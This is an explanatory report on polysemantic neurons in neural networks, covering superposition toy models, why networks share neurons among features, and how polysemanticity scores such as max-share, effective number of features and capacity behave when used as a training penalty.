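# Training neural networks against polysemantic neurons, and measuring polysemanticity

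## What a polysemantic neuron is, and the proposal to penalise it

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of a neural network that responds to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, regard these neurons as an obstacle because nobody can say in a phrase what one does. One proposed remedy is to measure how polysemantic the neurons are and add that measurement to the quantity that training minimises, so that the trained network has fewer polysemantic neurons.

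### Neurons, losses and penalties

A neural network is a long calculation that contains many adjustable numbers, its weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes that stand for pieces of text, and it passes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more adjustable number (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

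a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that input. With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, the inputs (3, 1) give an activation of 4. The inputs (1, 3) give a total of −2, so the activation is zero. A neuron responds to cats if its activation is high when the input shows a cat.

The weights start out random, and a training algorithm adjusts them to lower the task loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its job. A language model's job is to predict the next word, and its task loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The value of −ln p is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many times.

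The task loss depends only on the network's output, so it does not determine what any single neuron responds to. A penalty is a second number, added to the task loss, that grows with some property the designer does not want. Training minimises the sum, so it will make predictions slightly worse if that lowers the penalty by more than it raises the task loss.

### Two polysemantic neurons

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that researchers have studied neuron by neuron. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) checked whether these share a hidden resemblance, such as headlights that look like eyes. They used feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image to maximise the neuron's activation. The images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no property common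 to all of them.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the second example, which comes from a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of these neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask a server for a web page).

Much of the definition depends on what counts as "unrelated". InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to dog heads whether they face left or right, and Olah and colleagues do not count it as polysemantic, since both cases are dog heads. A person made that judgement, and any automatic measure has to reproduce it.

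Polysemantic neurons are common. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models. Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation. That figure somewhat overstates how common polysemantic neurons are, because a short explanation can also fail when a neuron has no recognisable pattern.

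Polysemantic neurons are a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of what a network represents. Elhage and colleagues want such a list for safety reasons. They would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive, by going through everything it represents and showing that certain mechanisms are absent. A list of the neurons would be enough if each had only one meaning, but polysemantic neurons have several. The problem grows when one tries to follow the calculation from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually.

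Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) warn in their survey, *Toward Transparent AI*, that explanations of polysemantic neurons are also more likely to be wrong or incomplete. Researchers usually interpret a neuron by looking at its top-activating examples, the inputs on which its activation is highest. In the small artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, many neurons had one primary meaning that accounted for nearly all the strongest activations, and other meanings that appeared only at weaker ones. Someone who looked only at the top examples would have concluded that each of those neurons had a single meaning.

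### Where the question makes sense

The activations of a layer of n neurons form a point in an n-dimensional space, and each neuron is one axis of that space. Whether the axes mean anything depends on the nonlinear function.

Suppose a layer has two numbers, one for "cat" and one for "car", and no nonlinear function acts on them. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the first number proportional to cat + car and the second to cat − car, so each responds to both. If the next layer's weights undo the rotation, the network produces exactly the same outputs as before. It would be odd to say that the network has become polysemantic, since only the coordinates have changed. Penalising polysemanticity in such a layer would achieve little, because training could lower the penalty by rotating the axes, which anyone can do just as well after training.

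A ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each number separately, so rotating the axes before the ReLU changes the output. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the axes of such a basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this experimentally. When new activation functions singled out a different set of directions, the activations clustered around those directions instead of the usual axes.

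In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the neurons in this sense are in the MLP layers. The residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results, has no nonlinear function of this kind. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), a privileged basis tends to emerge there anyway, which researchers attribute to Adam, a widely used training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) stresses that a privileged axis need not have a single meaning. Although the nonlinear function encourages features to line up with neurons, they often don't.

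### What counts as a feature

The "things" a neuron responds to are called features. In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "text in Korean". The literature uses the word less consistently. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that authors use it both for a property of the input and for the part of the model that represents that property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to neurons, directions in activation space and components of circuits, and attributes the inconsistency to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

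Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature as a property of the input.

- **Any function of the input.** This is too generous. "Cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat", and since every neuron computes some function of its input, no neuron could ever be polysemantic.
- **Any property that people can understand.** This leaves out properties that a network has found and people have not. A model that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described.
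- **Any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.** The authors wrote with this definition in mind, while conceding that it is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because the larger network usually does not exist.

None of these definitions has become standard. Chan writes that he has no good definition and knows of none in the literature. In the most recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a feature as a geometric structure in a layer's activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. They deliberately leave the structure's mathematical form open. They call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation in it and changing that activation alters the model's behaviour with respect to both.

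This matters for a penalty because counting a neuron's features requires first deciding what a feature is. A comment on Chan's post gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and examines a part of a network that tracks entropy. That part responds both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. The researcher concludes that it is polysemantic, but it represents a single quantity that the researcher doesn't know.

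### Polysemanticity and superposition

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe. It means that the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction and let the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others appear faintly active. When features are rarely active, the benefit of representing more of them usually outweighs the interference. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

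The reverse does not follow, and Chan describes several ways in which a neuron could be polysemantic without any superposition.

Training may simply stop at a good but untidy solution, in which a few features lie across the neurons although there was room for each to have its own. Two features that tend to occur together in the data may share a neuron. Or the task may call for a mixture. Chan trained a network of four neurons to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural way to do this uses the identity

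xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4,

and so the network needs neurons that respond to x + y. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would find a neuron that responds to both and call it polysemantic. Yet the problem has only two dimensions, and the network has neurons to spare.

Features may also not be directions. If they were, multiplying every activation in a layer by the same number should make each feature stronger or weaker without changing what it represents. Chan cites work by the company Conjecture in which scaling the activations of one InceptionV1 layer changed the meaning of what the later layers computed; in one example, the label for an image changed from "cougar" to "fire screen". The most extreme case is pure memorisation, where a network stores its data in something like a binary code and has no meaningful features. Chan doubts that ordinary training produces the extreme constructions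 known from theory.

He had no demonstration in a real model, and he expects superposition to account for a substantial fraction of observed polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for all the features. So a penalty that removes superposition may leave polysemantic neurons behind. Chan also warns of the opposite error, where methods that separate a small number of features can look like solutions to superposition when they have only dealt with the easier case.

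### The proposal

In its general form, the proposal is to train the network on

total loss = task loss + λP,

where P is a polysemanticity score, a number that is high when the neurons are polysemantic, and λ (lambda) is the penalty weight. With λ at zero, training proceeds as usual. As λ grows, training gives up more task performance for a lower P.

*SAFR* (2025) uses a loss of this form for a language network, adding two terms to the task loss, each with its own λ. One term discourages polysemantic representations of important words, while the other encourages polysemanticity for pairs of strongly correlated words, so a method of this kind need not reduce polysemanticity everywhere. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) introduces a score for the neurons of a trained image network and suggests using it as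 a penalty to study how much performance is lost in exchange for interpretability.

The formula leaves two questions open, and the first is what P should be. In practice, P has to be a proxy for the number of features in each neuron. Counting the features directly would require a list of them, which nobody has for a real network. A count also changes only in whole steps, while training requires a score that changes when a weight changes slightly.

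The other question is whether people understand a network better when its P is low. Training can lower P in ways the designer did not intend. If P measured only strong activations, for instance, neurons could keep all their extra meanings at weak ones. A low P shows that the optimisation worked, but finding out whether the neurons have become clearer requires a separate test that does not use P.

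### Where the idea comes from

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that it might be possible to train networks without polysemantic neurons. The idea took its present form in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition.

The first way is to create models without superposition. This was easy in their toy networks. They added λ‖h‖₁ to the loss, where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the hidden layer's activations, and superposition disappeared, but the task loss rose. They expected performance to fall a lot in real networks, but thought that even a weak model without superposition would be valuable for research, because researchers could use it to learn what the features are, which nobody knows for ordinary models.

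The second way is to train the model as usual and look for the feature directions afterwards. Researchers now mostly do this with sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as a sparse sum of many learned features. This doesn't change the model, so it can't hurt performance. But the analyst no longer knows how many features to look for, and the features found are not parts of the network as neurons are.

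The third approach is a hybrid that reduces superposition during training and then decodes what remains. Elhage and colleagues argue that the first small reduction should barely raise the task loss. Ordinary training settles at the amount of superposition that minimises this loss, where the slope is zero, so a small step δ away raises the loss only by something of the order of δ². The argument does not establish whether a reduction that small would be useful, or how much further superposition can be reduced before the loss rises noticeably.

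A year later, members of the same group at Anthropic had given up on the first approach. Bricken and colleagues report training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that the approach was "more fundamentally non-viable" for language models than they had thought, and turned to sparse autoencoders.

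Other researchers have continued trying to build interpretability into networks during training. Barez and colleagues describe a family of such methods, including training with most weights at zero, and treat them as a research programme parallel to decomposing networks after training. They add that interpretability is a matter of degree, and that current methods make networks easier to analyse but not fully understandable.

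## Why networks learn polysemantic neurons

A penalty's effect on the task loss depends on why the network has polysemantic neurons. Removing them will raise the loss if they help to lower it, but may not if they are an accident of training. Researchers have produced both kinds of polysemantic neuron in toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data. The experimenters choose the features, so it is clear what each neuron represents.

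### The toy model of superposition

The model that most later work builds on comes from Elhage and colleagues. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is usually absent, in which case its number is zero; when it is present, its number is a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to pass this list through a hidden layer of only m numbers, with m smaller than n, and reproduce it on the other side:

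h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. The transpose Wᵀ is used to recover the features from that layer. The loss is the sum over all features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i.

Suppose that only feature i is present and that the biases are zero. The network's output for feature i is then ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ, and its output for any other feature j, which ought to be zero, is ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)xᵢ. The loss on this input is

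xᵢ² [ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)² ],

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term shrinks as Wᵢ approaches length one, and Elhage and colleagues call this gain the feature benefit. The second term is the interference. If two directions point away from each other, Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, so features in opposite directions do not disturb each other unless both are present.

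More elaborate arrangements work the same way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features in a plane, with 120 degrees between each pair. The network recovers any one of them perfectly when it occurs alone. When all three occur at equal strength, their directions cancel, and the hidden layer is in the same state as when no feature is present.

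The ReLU on the output is essential because, without it, interference adds to the loss whether it is positive or negative, and representing more than m features never lowers the loss. Elhage and colleagues trained a linear network without the ReLU for comparison, and it always kept only the m most important features, however rare the features were.

The version with a ReLU behaved differently. In one experiment it had 20 features and a hidden layer of five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network represented the five most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at first by placing the less important ones in opposite pairs. The most important features were the last to share a dimension.

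These transitions are sharp. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues plotted the number of dimensions per represented feature as the features became rarer. The curve leveled off at one, where each feature has its own dimension, and again at one half, where the features form opposite pairs. They compared this to a phase change, such as water freezing, and found it somewhat encouraging because it suggests that superposition disappears altogether under some conditions.

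### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows how strong the incentive to share can be. Two equally important features, each present independently with probability p, have to share a single dimension, and the biases are zero.

One option is to represent the first feature and ignore the second, with W = [1, 0]. The error is then x₂², which averages 1/3 when the second feature is present, so the expected loss is p/3.

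The other option is to store them in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1], so the hidden number is x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is present, the network reproduces it exactly. If both are present, which happens with probability p², the network underestimates the larger by the value of the smaller and outputs zero for the smaller. Both errors therefore equal the smaller value. Its square averages 1/6, so the two squared errors give an expected loss of p² × 2/6 = p²/3.

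Sharing is cheaper by a factor of 1/p. At p = 0.01 it costs a hundredth of what ignoring a feature costs.

Tom McGrath, then a researcher at DeepMind, solved this case exactly in a comment published with the paper, and found a solution missing from the paper's own analysis. Both features can point the same way, with W = [1/√2, 1/√2], so that the network outputs their average for both. The loss is then p/3 − p²/4.

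| Probability p | Ignore one feature | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.270 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 | 0.0033 |

Of these three arrangements, the same direction is best when p is above 4/7, and opposite directions are best when p is below 4/7. The loss of the best arrangement has a kink at p = 4/7, where the loss curves of these two arrangements cross. This is the simplest example of the sharp transitions in the larger models.

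Whether sharing helps also depends on the features' importance. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, ignoring it gives a loss of p/30, while using opposite directions gives 1.1p²/6. Sharing then has the lower loss only when p is below about 0.18. A less important feature must be rarer for the benefit of representing it to outweigh its interference with a more important one.

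The value of p below which sharing a dimension is better than ignoring a feature depends on the setup. Shi and colleagues analyse a case in which a present feature always has the value 1. Ignoring one feature gives a loss of p and sharing gives a loss of 2p², so sharing is better when p is below one half. They also show that no linear read-out can recover more than half of the variance of either feature from the shared dimension, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, the proportion recovered approaches 100 per cent as p falls.

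### From shared directions to polysemantic neurons

The hidden layer in this model is linear, so it contains no neurons in the strict sense. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer as well and trained a model with five neurons on ten features. When the features were common, each neuron represented one feature. When each feature was present between 5 and 8 per cent of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic. Below about 4 per cent, each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

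This network didn't need the hidden ReLU, and training found weights that bypassed it whenever possible. The next experiment therefore used a task that requires the nonlinearity: outputting the absolute value of every feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network without superposition needs two neurons for each feature. The network had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features separately. When features were common, the neurons were again monosemantic. When features were rare, the network computed absolute values for more than 20 of them, and its neurons became polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while others responded to several features. Networks can therefore compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

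The toy models also suggest why the meanings of a polysemantic neuron are so often unrelated. Features that rarely appear in the same input interfere least when they share a neuron, and such features often have little to do with one another. When Elhage and colleagues made some features mutually exclusive, training tended to point them in opposite directions. Features that usually occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room.

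Several outside researchers, including teams at Redwood Research and OpenAI, reproduced the main results. *The Persian Rug* (2024) later solved the model mathematically for large numbers of interchangeable features, and found that at high sparsity the model's loss is close to the best among recently proposed architectures. The result is solid for this model, but it is less certain how far it carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably generalise, but were much less sure about the geometric patterns.

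### Collisions by chance

In the toy model, neurons become polysemantic because there are fewer hidden units than features. *Incidental polysemanticity*, by Lecomte and colleagues, showed that this can also happen when a network has at least as many hidden units as its n features. Their network is similar to the one above. Each input contains one feature, and the network has no biases. They added an L1 penalty, the same term λ‖h‖₁ that removed superposition for Elhage and colleagues. Because the hidden layer has no nonlinear function, this penalty is what makes the individual units meaningful.

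Training starts from small random weights, so each feature is initially spread across all the units. The feature benefit then increases each of the feature's weights in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty reduces them all at the same rate. Weights above a threshold therefore grow, and those below it shrink to zero. The threshold rises as the smaller weights disappear, until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

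This process can put two features on the same unit. Suppose "dog" and "aeroplane" both have their largest initial weight on unit 7. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere with each other, and at least one of the weights soon drops to zero. If the signs are opposite, the unit is positive for dogs and negative for aeroplanes, the output ReLU separates them, and the arrangement is stable.

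The number of these collisions is easy to estimate. Two given features have their largest weight on the same unit with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and in half of the collisions the signs are opposite. The expected number of polysemantic units is therefore roughly

n² / 4m.

Lecomte and colleagues tested this estimate with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units, and it was fairly accurate. It predicts about 64 polysemantic units with one unit per feature, and about four with sixteen units per feature. Bringing the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 units.

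In this network, however, the L1 penalty produces the competition that leaves two features on one unit, and then does nothing to separate them. The penalty is the same whether the features share a unit or occupy separate ones. The task loss is also the same, because the two features never appear together in the network's inputs.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later paper by the same group, finds that noise in the neurons also leads to incidental polysemanticity. A likely reason is that noise can act like a sparsity penalty. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training on noisy inputs implicitly adds terms to the loss that make neurons fire sparsely. Removing an explicit L1 penalty would therefore not necessarily prevent collisions.

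The set-up is quite artificial. One commenter on the original post objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall a great deal, perhaps to zero, if they sometimes did. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features co-occur very rarely in practice, but agreed that the effect of co-occurrence needed testing. The shared units also depend on negative activations. A neuron with its own ReLU cannot have a negative activation, so the network needs another way to distinguish two features that share it, such as context. Lecomte and colleagues suggested this but did not demonstrate it in the post.

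### Competition for limited room

The two-feature calculation shows when sharing helps, but a real layer has many features of unequal importance. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a problem of allocating capacity. A layer with D dimensions has D units of capacity, and each feature receives between zero and one unit. A feature with a full unit has a dimension to itself, while a feature with a fraction of a unit shares. This account complements the superposition explanation by predicting which features will be in superposition.

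The loss is lowest when moving capacity from one feature to another would not reduce it. Adding the same small amount of capacity to any feature that has a fraction of a dimension must therefore reduce the loss equally. A feature gets a full dimension if it is so important that the last bit of that dimension still reduces the loss by more than this. If even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less, the feature gets none.

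Features are more likely to share a dimension when capacity has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra portion of a dimension lowers a feature's loss by less than the one before. Suppose two equally important features compete for one dimension. If the first half of a dimension lowers a feature's loss by 8 and the second half by only 2, splitting the dimension lowers total loss by 16, while giving it all to one feature lowers it by 10. Increasing returns instead favour giving each feature a whole dimension or none, because if the first half lowers the loss by 2 and the second by 8, splitting lowers total loss by only 4, while giving it all to one feature still lowers it by 10.

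Giving a rare feature a larger share of a dimension has steeply diminishing returns. In the example with p = 0.01, each feature gets half a dimension, which removes 99.5 per cent of the loss that a whole dimension would remove.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out the details for a network whose task is to compute a weighted sum of squares, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The network has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares its input. Its expected loss is

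(k − 1) Σ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The first term measures how badly the network captures the real effect of each feature. The second measures the spurious effects that it adds when features overlap. The number k is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally far from it. The larger k is, the more the first term dominates, and the more overlap is worth tolerating.

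If the kurtosis k is at most 3, the value for a normal distribution, the D most important features can each take a whole dimension and the network ignores the rest. If k is greater than 3, features with importance between 2t/(k − 1) and t share dimensions, where t is the importance at which a feature gets its own dimension. For a feature that is present with probability p and uniformly distributed around zero when present, k = 9/(5p), so sharing begins when p falls below 0.6. The lower limit for sharing is about t/8 at p = 0.1 and about t/90 at p = 0.01.

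Training experiments with squared, ReLU and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) activations gave the same general pattern, but the details varied. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, with six features in three dimensions, even a feature far more important than all the others could end up sharing dimensions with them. That model also tended to form small, separate groups of features, such as pairs, while the sum-of-squares network put all its sharing features into one large group. Small groups may give a neuron only two or three meanings, whereas one large group is likely to make every neuron respond to many features. Architecture can therefore affect both whether neurons are polysemantic and how polysemantic they are.

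Shi and colleagues add that the threshold of 3 is specific to this loss and should not be applied to other networks. Limited capacity can also lead to polysemantic neurons where superposition is impossible, as in the language models that Bricken and colleagues trained with only one neuron active at a time. They attributed this to the word-prediction loss, which can be lower when a neuron represents several features ambiguously than when it represents one precisely.

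### What the causes imply for a penalty

When two features share a neuron by chance, separating them need not increase the loss. In the network of Lecomte and colleagues, the shared and separate arrangements have exactly the same loss, and if the two features occasionally occurred together, separating them would lower the task loss. The difficulty is getting training to separate them. Adding neurons is inefficient because the number of collisions falls only in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. An L1 penalty is the same for both arrangements, so a useful penalty would have to target sharing specifically. Lecomte and colleagues also suggest a more direct repair, which they did not report trying. It involves copying the polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and continuing training in the hope that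 each copy will keep one of the features.

Penalising useful sharing can make a network lose features, because the penalty adds no neurons. If it forces each neuron to represent a single feature, a layer with m neurons can keep at most m features and has to drop the others. In the two-feature case, this multiplies the loss by 1/p. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people who are mentioned in fewer than one in a million tokens (words or parts of words). Dropping one such feature would hardly change the average loss, but dropping a million of them might. The penalised network's neurons would be easier to interpret partly because the network represented fewer features. Adding neurons does reduce this kind of sharing, since the pressure to share disappears once every feature can have its own neuron.

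No one knows how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in real networks. Shi and colleagues note that a list of what each neuron responds to cannot settle this, because it does not show how many features the layer represents or whether their directions overlap. In language models, a neuron that seems to respond to several concepts may also be responding to one word with several senses, a possibility that *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines.

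One possible test is to train the same network from several random starting points. Chance collisions should put different features together in a neuron each time, while superposition should be more consistent, because in the toy models the correlations between features strongly influence which ones are represented together. Another test is to reduce polysemanticity step by step and record the task loss, since any polysemanticity that can be removed without raising the loss was not helping the network perform the task. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* ends by calling for measurements of this kind.

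## Scoring a neuron when the features are known

Polysemanticity scores are easiest to define in synthetic tasks, where the experimenter can present the known features to the network one at a time. This gives an exact list of each neuron's responses, with one number per feature. The hard part is reducing this list to a single score.

### The strongest response as a share of the total

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on data with 512 artificial features. In their main task, a fixed random matrix compresses the features into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover all 512 from these, usually with a layer of 1,024 neurons. To score the neurons, they presented each feature alone, with a value of 1. If aⱼ is a neuron's activation on feature j, its score is

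r = max aⱼ / (δ + Σ max(0, aⱼ)),

which is the strongest response divided by the sum of the positive responses. The constant δ is 10⁻¹⁰ and only prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds to a single feature has r = 1, and one that responds equally to k features has r = 1/k.

Jermyn and colleagues generally call a neuron monosemantic if r is above 0.999, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. This is strict because the other 511 responses can add up to only about a thousandth of the strongest. Neurons can meet it because the ReLU turns weak responses into exact zeros, and many neurons in the trained networks had an r of almost exactly 1. In one network, 508 of the 512 features had at least one neuron above the threshold, and the other four had neurons with r between 0.9 and 0.999.

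r is harder to interpret when it is not close to 1, because it depends only on the strongest response and the total. For example, a neuron with responses (1, 1, 0, 0) and one with responses (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have r = 0.5, although the first responds to two features and the second to four.

### Counting the features

A score that does register this change is the effective number of features:

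(Σ|aⱼ|)² / Σaⱼ².

If a neuron responds equally to k features and not at all to the others, the formula gives exactly k, so responses of (1, 1, 0, 0) give 2 effective features. If its responses to the k features are unequal, the result is between 1 and k. For example, (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) gives 4/1.375, or about 2.9. Yang, Wen and Li (2019), in *DeepHoyer*, applied the same formula to a network's weights, as a training penalty meant to set most of them to zero. They point out that it has the same range as a count of the nonzero entries, from 1 to the length of the list, and that multiplying every entry by the same nonzero number does not change it.

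A third option is to square the responses before computing the strongest one's share of the total. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, used a score of this type for networks trained on data from 25 artificial clusters. They divided a neuron's mean squared activation on its own cluster by the sum of its mean squared activations on all the clusters, and counted the neuron as monosemantic if the result was above one half. A neuron that responded equally to every cluster would score 0.04.

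| Responses | r | Effective number | Squared share of the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.73 |
| 1, then 500 responses of 0.001 | 0.67 | 2.2 | 0.9995 |

The scores rank the two middle neurons differently. The neuron with four responses is more polysemantic by the effective number, the one with two is more polysemantic by the squared share, and they are equal by r. This is because the effective number measures how many features a neuron responds to, while the squared share measures how far one feature dominates. The effective number is therefore more useful for compiling a complete list of what the network represents, and the squared share for judging how misleading it would be to name the neuron after its main feature.

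The neuron in the last row has one meaning for most purposes, but its r is the same as that of a neuron with responses (1, 0.5), because its 500 very weak responses add up to half of the strongest one. Squaring the responses almost eliminates the contribution of the weak ones.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, by Hurley and Rickard (2008), tested fifteen measures of how concentrated a list of numbers is against six desirable properties. Only the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, had all six. But a good measure of concentration is not necessarily a good measure of polysemanticity, because the Gini index can change with the number of features in the list even when the neuron stays the same. For a neuron that responds equally to k of n features, the index is 1 − k/n. A neuron with two meanings therefore scores 0.5 if the list has four features and 0.996 if it has 512,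 while its effective number is 2 in both cases.

### Scoring features instead of neurons

The toy-model literature also has a score for features. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is the feature's direction Wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes i itself. The denominator measures how much all the features, including this one, lie along feature i's direction. A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1. Two equally long features in opposite directions have D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each. Three in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 each.

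This is the same quantity as the capacity of Scherlis and colleagues, who write it as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

Multiplying the numerator and denominator of D by ‖Wᵢ‖² gives C. The numerator becomes ‖Wᵢ‖⁴, which is (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)², and in the denominator the extra factor turns each Ŵᵢ back into Wᵢ. The formula is undefined if Wᵢ is zero, so Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to zero in that case. They also show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between a feature's true value and the value recovered by multiplying by W and then by its transpose. A capacity of 1/2 then means half of the variation in the recovered value comes from the feature itself and the rest is interference.

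D measures whether features interfere with one another, not whether neurons have single meanings. Suppose two neurons each store one feature, with W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1). Both features have D = 1 and both neurons have r = 1. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees gives W₁ = (0.71, −0.71) and W₂ = (0.71, 0.71). D is still 1 for both features, because it depends only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them, which a rotation preserves. But the first neuron now responds equally to both features, so its r falls to 0.5. A penalty based on D could therefore remove superposition and still leave every neuron polysemantic.

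A further problem is that the sum of D over all features can reach its maximum, the number of dimensions, with or without superposition. If two features have weights w₁ and w₂ on a single dimension, their capacities are w₁²/(w₁² + w₂²) and w₂²/(w₁² + w₂²). These add up to 1 whether the network splits the dimension equally between the features or drops one of them.

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to evaluate logical formulas, treated each clause as a feature, and used total capacity as one of two measures of polysemanticity. Spreading the same number of non-zero weights over more neurons raised total capacity. But where there were fewer neurons than clauses, adding neurons also raised the maximum possible total, so some of the increase may reflect that higher maximum.

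Their other measure was the average cosine similarity between the neurons' weight vectors, which they took to be lower when neurons are less polysemantic. This also has exceptions. Neurons with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) both respond to two features but have a similarity of zero, and two monosemantic neurons for the same feature have a similarity of one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, a 2025 paper on sparse autoencoders, instead compares each neuron's weights with the true features and takes the highest cosine similarity. This avoids both problems, because the result is 1 only if the neuron's weights point in the same direction as a feature.

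### Choices that change the score

The score r gives every feature equal weight, however often it occurs. If a neuron responds equally to one feature present in 10 per cent of inputs and another present in 0.1 per cent, its r is 0.5. Weighting the responses by frequency would raise this to 0.99. The weighted score describes what the neuron usually does, but rare meanings barely lower it, and a safety researcher may be looking for exactly those. The choice has a large effect when frequencies are very unequal, as in some of the data that Jermyn and colleagues used, where the most common feature was more than 900 times as frequent as the rarest.

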